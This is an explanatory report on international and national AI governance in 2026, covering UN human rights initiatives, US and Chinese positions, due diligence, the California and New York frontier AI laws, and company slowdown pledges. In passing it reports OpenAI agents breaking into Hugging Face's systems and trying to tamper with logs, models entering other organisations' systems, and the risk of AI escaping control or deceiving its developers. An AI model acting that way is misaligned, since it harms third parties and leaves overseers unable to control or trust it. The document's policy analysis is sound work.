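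The boldest provision in La Télé's summary is a ban on any AI application that fails to respect human rights. The ban has no threshold, inspector or penalty, and governments disagree about what respecting human rights involves. In March 2024 the General Assembly had already called on states to stop using AI that can't operate in line with human rights law. The summary doesn't mention AI escaping human control or outside verification of safety claims, the two subjects Türk had been most urgent about.

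This resolution, which Swiss and Bangladeshi reports call the Council's first on AI, is the first devoted entirely to AI, but the Council had dealt with AI before. When it renewed a resolution on new technologies in 2023, the sponsors, including Austria and South Korea, chose to focus on AI, according to the digital rights group GPD (2023). The Council adopted another version without a vote in July 2025 (UN Human Rights Council, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, 2025).

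In *HRC63* (2026), a joint assessment published by the International Service for Human Rights, NGOs welcomed the new text's attention to the environment and to the concentration of wealth from AI. They regretted that it says too little about surveillance and freedom of assembly, and wanted stronger language on groups that already face discrimination. The effort to reach consensus may explain these gaps. Any of the 47 members, including China, could have demanded a vote, so the sponsors had reason to avoid wording that governments with large surveillance systems would resist.

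The Council also adopted a resolution by consensus on protecting women and girls from abuse through digital technology. It passed 37 resolutions during the session, according to Velez.

Under the AI resolution, the Council will discuss the subject in June 2027, and Türk's office must submit a report within a year. The office's regular budget for 2026 is $221 million, a tenth less than in 2025, and by late August it had received only about 80% of that. The whole regular budget would cover less than six days of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, though the office also receives voluntary donations. The Deputy High Commissioner told the August meeting that several reports would be late because of staff shortages.

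### The American and Chinese positions

The United States used to lead on AI at the UN. In March 2024 it drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that more than 120 other countries sponsored the resolution and that the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

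The Trump administration, by contrast, accused international bodies in its July 2025 AI plan of promoting burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and values that America doesn't share, sometimes under the influence of Chinese companies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The same month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios again rejected global AI governance at a summit in New Delhi, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would hold back the technology's benefits.

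The United States, the main host country, also objects to some national rules when they affect American companies. After the Commission fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The State Department described European regulation of platforms, Türk's example of progress, as censorship of Americans.

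The American position leaves some room for cooperation, since a government can reject central control by the UN and still make agreements with particular countries. The US Treasury secretary's participation in the Paris talks in November suggests the administration will at least discuss shared risks.

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and argues that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes what it calls exclusive groups and technological barriers, by which it mostly means American export controls. It also says AI should remain under human control, so it agrees in principle with Türk's main point.

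In the Council, however, China talks about AI mainly as a way to improve people's lives. In early July its ambassador spoke for 65 countries on using AI to help people with disabilities, according to China.org.cn's *China hält gemeinsame Rede im UN-Menschenrechtsrat zur Förderung barrierefreier KI-Entwicklung* (2026). At a side event held by the Chinese mission in September, a diplomat, Wang Nian, called for a "people-centered, inclusive, and mutually beneficial" approach, and another speaker described AI as a double-edged sword, according to Xinhua's *China hosts event themed "AI empowering human rights development" in Geneva* (2026). The Council also adopted China's proposed resolution on "accessibility for all", according to China Daily's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026).

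Better wheelchairs and brain implants would advance people's rights. But this account leaves out how Chinese police use facial recognition in Xinjiang, a region Türk criticised in the same speech. Velez objects that China, Russia and others present technical cooperation as a substitute for scrutiny. China's support for the UN is also limited, because it favours a process in which governments help each other and nobody inspects them. Türk's independent verification would require inspections of Chinese developers too.

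### Guterres's one-year deadline

Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the Council on 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight could be a starting point, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune.

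Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said the summit's participants had called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could have basic computing power. The two requests conflict slightly, because inspectors would have more places to check if more countries had large numbers of chips. But countries are more likely to accept limits on a technology if they benefit from it.

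Guterres repeated his appeal to the Security Council the next day in more detail. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and said companies must be accountable for what they build (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This is close to Türk's request, but "baselines" are easier to negotiate than red lines because governments can set them low and raise them later. Guterres also repeated his call for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, three days after the arms conference in Geneva failed to agree to such talks.

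The deadline is ambitious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to seek a commitment that no government has made. Governments could draft a text at the Dialogue's next meeting and at an AI summit planned for Geneva in June 2027. It seems possible for them to agree on a short political declaration by November 2027, but not on a framework with inspectors.

### Was "where is the action?" a fair question?

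Türk's question can fairly be asked of the UN. Its member states have created a forum and a panel, adopted several resolutions and heard two UN leaders ask them to do more. No AI company has had to change anything as a result. Member states haven't even agreed on a description of an unacceptable AI system that an inspector could use.

The question is less fair when asked of national and regional governments. The Commission can now make a developer hand over documents or withdraw a model, and it was already sending requests for information when Türk spoke. American states have also passed laws on frontier AI. But so far these governments have mostly written rules and requested information. By early December the Commission had not fined any developer under its new powers over general-purpose models.

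He also claimed that delay benefits only the big technology companies and those around them, which goes too far. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, because hardly anyone outside the field was thinking about them. Legislators added the rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If they had passed the draft quickly, the EU's law would have had no rules for the most important kind of AI. Waiting can therefore improve a law, but this argument is much weaker now that the main dangers are easier to see.

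There is also a good case for leaving AI rules mostly to national governments and the EU. They have courts, inspectors and fines, and can change a rule when it fails. Different countries can try different approaches, so one bad idea doesn't affect everyone. UN negotiators usually look for consensus, which gives the least willing government a lot of influence, and some of the governments negotiating use AI to watch their own citizens. Because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, an agreement between those two countries would achieve more than a text signed by the other 191 UN members.

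But national rules work best for countries with a large market or a leading AI company. The EU can threaten to shut a model out of a market of about 450 million people, but Barbados's market is too small to make such a threat credible. A government may also hesitate to restrict its own developers if it fears that foreign ones will overtake them, so national rules can all end up weaker than governments would like. And AI agents can break into servers in another country as easily as in their own. Ressa told Kawamori that no country could deal with AI alone, which is true at least of an AI system that has escaped.

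Aviation, one of Guterres's examples, combines the two approaches. A UN agency sets minimum standards for international flights, and national authorities license the pilots and ground unsafe planes. Governments accept this because airlines need other countries' permission to land, so ignoring the standards costs money. AI will have no equivalent of a landing permit unless big markets such as the EU require one. The Commission's power to keep a model off the EU market could serve that purpose, and it doesn't depend on American or Chinese agreement.

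## Türk's letter to companies and governments, and what followed

On 14 September Türk wrote to AI companies, as he had promised, in an open letter also addressed to governments. By then far more people were paying attention to existential risk from AI than a week earlier, because an Anthropic researcher had resigned and said publicly that the people building AI feared it could kill everyone.

### The week before the letter

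Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that executives admit their fear in private but use milder words with the press. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to believe his warning was a kind of advertising, as many people suspect such warnings are.

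Coxon's main complaint was about competition. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to NDTV, he doubted that anyone was on track to prevent a global race and thought preventing one might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

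Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right. In another Fortune report (2026), he gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about superintelligence that emerges once AI improves itself. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

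Hubinger's percentage is a guess, like those other insiders have given. His remark about the lack of a plan is better evidence, because he leads the research that would have to produce one and his employer had nothing obvious to gain from the admission.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wanted companies to keep developing AI but take the time needed for safeguards, and he called for outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to Global Issues. The AFP report in The New Indian Express describes the proposal more strongly, as a coordinated slowdown.

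### What Türk asked for

Türk welcomed Amodei's essay and the industry's attempts to regulate itself, but wrote that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He complained that humanity depended almost completely on "a small number of powerful companies" to make good decisions about AI.

He asked the countries that host frontier AI companies to require reports of serious incidents from those companies, verify what their models can do, and make human rights due diligence compulsory. Such due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for the harm it may do to people's rights. He said that companies in the United States and China lead in AI, and asked the two countries to align their rules so that competition between them did not cause a "race to the bottom". He also urged states and companies to work together through international bodies.

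These requests are more practical than those in the speech. A legislature can write a duty to report incidents into law, but nobody knows how to do that with a "cast iron guarantee". The accounts of the letter by Global Issues and AFP include neither that phrase nor red lines, his main request a week earlier. Türk may have decided that governments would accept duties to report and check more readily than a list of prohibitions.

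Türk's response to the industry's frequent claim that safety rules slow innovation was weak. He replied that nobody should have to give up their rights in exchange for progress, but that doesn't show the claim is wrong, since rules could slow innovation and still be worth having. He was more convincing when he wrote that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept", and that people now entering adulthood will live with decisions they had no say in.

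### What international law requires

Türk has firmer legal grounds for his demands on governments than for what he asks of companies. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and a state's duties include protecting people from private parties. The UN committee that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights wrote in 2018 that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and organisations, and a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies.

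In 1992 the United States ratified that covenant, which protects life, privacy and personal security. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. China has ratified the companion covenant on economic and social rights, which covers food and health, but the United States has not. Each government therefore has a treaty duty to protect only some of the rights that Türk's letter listed. These duties are hard to enforce because the United States ratified the first covenant on the understanding that American courts would not apply it directly, and no international court can order either government to regulate its AI companies.

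Companies are not parties to these treaties. Their responsibilities come from the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, companies should respect people's rights wherever they operate, even where local law doesn't require it, and help put right the harm they cause. A later Council text calls states "the primary duty-bearers" and only encourages technology companies to apply the principles.

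UN experts had already applied the principles to AI. In a report to the Council, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) examined companies that buy and use AI but don't develop it. It found that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws, but that the laws were fragmented and had broad exceptions, according to ReliefWeb. Türk's office wrote a separate report on companies that design and develop AI, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *artificial intelligence (AI)*.

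In June 2026, Türk's office published a report on what due diligence requires of states themselves. García Salamanca gives the fullest analysis in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*. The office argues that states need no new legal principle for AI, because international law already obliges them to act against dangers they know or ought to know about.

It bases this on two cases. Fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farmland across the border in Washington State, and arbitrators held Canada responsible in 1941. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. If an AI agent left an American data centre and broke into servers in another country, the case would resemble Trail fairly closely.

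The office also relies on a 2025 opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on the climate emergency. The judges called for independent monitoring, access to a remedy, and forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science. The opinion may persuade other courts, but neither the United States nor China is under that court's jurisdiction.

The office considers AI difficult to govern partly because its workings are opaque, it depends on enormous amounts of data, and its supply chains cross so many borders that no single state oversees them all. Scale is another problem, since even a small error rate can harm many people. If a model answered a billion requests a day and gave dangerous advice once in a million answers, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

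The UN human rights office says a state may have to stop using AI or ban it in a sensitive area, such as policing, border control, welfare or the armed forces, if the state can't adequately assess or reduce the risks there. The office also recommends public registers of the AI systems governments use and the right to challenge decisions made with AI, according to CADE Project's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

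The report supports Türk well on incidents like July's. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems, no government could plausibly say it hadn't foreseen the next case. The report supports him less on extinction, because it relies mainly on risks researchers have already documented, such as biased decisions. Its examples of precaution are also about using AI in particular public services, so Türk would need a further argument to apply the same precaution to building more capable models.

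García Salamanca points out that the office proposes no way to enforce any of this against an unwilling state. The office closes by recommending that governments use its own advisory services.

### Due diligence for one release

Suppose a company plans a frontier model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Guiding Principles tell companies to begin due diligence as early as possible, so the company should start before training. Its due diligence would cover internal tests and the contractors who run them. It would also cover a research model that is never sold, like the one behind July's break-in, though the EU's AI Act may not cover such a model.

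The company would begin by listing the people it could harm, many of whom will never be its customers. Patients could die if criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The company's AI agents could break into a stranger's servers during a test. Workers who label its training data might be badly paid or have to look at disturbing material, and an employer could use the model to screen job applicants unfairly. The company should consult these people or somebody who can speak for them, such as hospital security staff and the labellers' unions.

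If the company couldn't deal with both risks at once, it would deal with the hospital risk first. Unfair screening is probably more likely than an attack that kills patients, but deaths are more severe and irreversible. For the first few months, the company might give the model only to people who defend hospitals and other essential services, while it improved the filters that block criminal requests. If the filters still failed in testing, it should delay the wider release.

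The company's obligations to people depend on its part in the harm. If its own agent breaks into a server, the company has caused the harm and should stop the agent and compensate the owner. If it releases the model after staff warn that the filters are weak, and criminals then use it against a hospital, the company has arguably contributed to the attack and shares the responsibility. If an employer breaks the terms of use to reject applicants because of their race, the company may have done nothing wrong itself, but it should use its influence over the employer, if necessary by cutting off access.

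After the release, the company would monitor attacks, complaints and near misses, and publish enough information for outsiders to judge whether its precautions work. It would also need a complaints procedure that people without an account could use.

Leading developers already do some of this. Their safety reports cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, often in great detail. The reports cover data labellers and rejected job applicants much less thoroughly, and seldom explain how a person with no ties to the company could get compensation.

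The procedure is less helpful for existential risk. The company would have to consult everyone, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to compensate. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should take irreversible harm very seriously, but they don't specify how small the probability must be before it may go ahead. A company that conscientiously followed every step could still release the model at a risk that most people would refuse. This is probably the best reason for Türk's objection to companies deciding for the rest of the world, and for having a government or independent body make the final decision on the gravest risks.

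### Can the companies regulate themselves?

There is a reasonable case for relying on the companies, at least for now. They understand their models better than any regulator, and they can change a test or postpone a training run within days, while a law may take years. Voluntary measures can cover research that current laws exempt. Legislators may also choose the wrong rule and then find it hard to change.

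Competition is the main problem with this. Two companies may both prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better commercially if it continues while the other waits, and each knows that the other is in the same position. So both may continue although neither wants to. Amodei's rivals gave up nothing by praising his essay. An agreement on dates and on someone to check compliance would have been more informative. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is among the supporters that Global Issues lists.

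A law would apply to every developer in its territory, so no company would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. It would also cover companies whose leaders don't believe in the danger. The human rights institute IHRB argued in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that companies have responsibilities that self-regulation alone can't fulfil. It wanted developers of high-risk systems to be required to disclose risks before release and accept independent audits.

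Like Türk, Amodei asked for outside evaluation and cooperation between governments. They differ more over who should make the final decision. A company that invites evaluators can still release a model that worries them, unless a government has the power to stop it.

### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation.

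| What Türk asked for | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | A break-in that injures nobody may not count |
| Checks on what models can do | Large developers publish their risk assessments and describe any role outsiders played | Developers publish how they assess and reduce severe risks | No duty to let outsiders test a model |
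| Compulsory human rights due diligence | None | None | Discrimination, privacy and working conditions |
| Agreement between the US and China | Beyond a state's powers | Beyond a state's powers | Only the federal government can negotiate it |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The break-in at Hugging Face caused neither kind of harm. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, but the company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of that definition.

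OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public a day after linking its agents to the intrusion, well within either state's deadline, so a stricter deadline would have changed nothing in July. A legal duty to report near misses might have helped more, because it would have covered the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, when agents were already reaching the internet. Airlines in many countries already have such a duty.

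The laws could also miss some of the models they were written for. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies have learned to get more out of the same computing power, so a threshold that looked high when legislators chose it now excludes very capable models. That supports the companies' warning about fixed rules, though legislators could respond by measuring what a model can do instead of how much computing its training used.

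California requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which matters after a week in which the public learned much from one researcher's resignation. Illinois will add compulsory audits in 2028.

Neither state has a law requiring anything like the due diligence Türk describes. The closest law is the EU's directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, which García Salamanca lists among the emerging models. The directive will require companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers, so it could help data labellers. It covers much less of what customers do with a product after buying it, and the EU has postponed it to 2029 and limited it to very large companies.

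### What the companies did next

No AI company appears to have answered Türk's letter publicly. Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council later in September. They warned of the risk of losing control to AI and called for global cooperation on rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BMGK'de yapay zeka şirketlerinin yöneticileri, düzenleme için küresel işbirliği çağrısında bulundu*. That is close to what Türk wanted. Their preference for the Security Council over the Human Rights Council isn't surprising, since its decisions can be binding, although the United States and China can each veto them.

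A coalition of 80 organisations and experts endorsed an open letter on putting human rights at the centre of AI governance, which APC published on 2 October as *MAP-AI Open Letter*. More than 60 organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Türk had not asked for a moratorium in either his speech or his letter.

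In his speech, Türk had also wanted the industry to collaborate more on security, and some of that work was already under way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that in late August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called in a letter for a global effort to strengthen defences against cyberattacks that use AI. They warned of a "limited window" before such attacks became far more common. The letter was about protecting others from attackers, but Türk was at least as worried about what the companies' own agents might do.

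On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under competition law. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

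American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although it argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The subscribers still have to show there was an agreement. Several executives who praise the same essay may simply think it is right, and companies are allowed to lobby together for new rules.

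Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing the dates and training limits that would make a slowdown work. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better, because it could let rivals share information about dangerous behaviour without letting them fix prices. A law imposing the slowdown would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything.

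Türk was no more satisfied by November. He said AI was being run in an almost medieval way, according to Euronews' *BM insan hakları şefi Türk* (2026). By then, outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. This was part of what he wanted, but there is no sign that his letter prompted it.

Amodei announced the most concrete step on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more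 capable. Its smaller-scale research continues.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is only about 6% of the delay, presumably because other developers carry on and Anthropic's own researchers can do other useful work in the meantime.

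The estimate leaves out how much safer six more weeks of security and alignment work might make the next model, which was Amodei's stated purpose for the delay. If Anthropic fixes a flaw that would have let somebody steal the model, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. But the delay gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare. The other leading developers would have to wait too for the world to gain much more time, and since September they have had to consider whether such an agreement would be legal.
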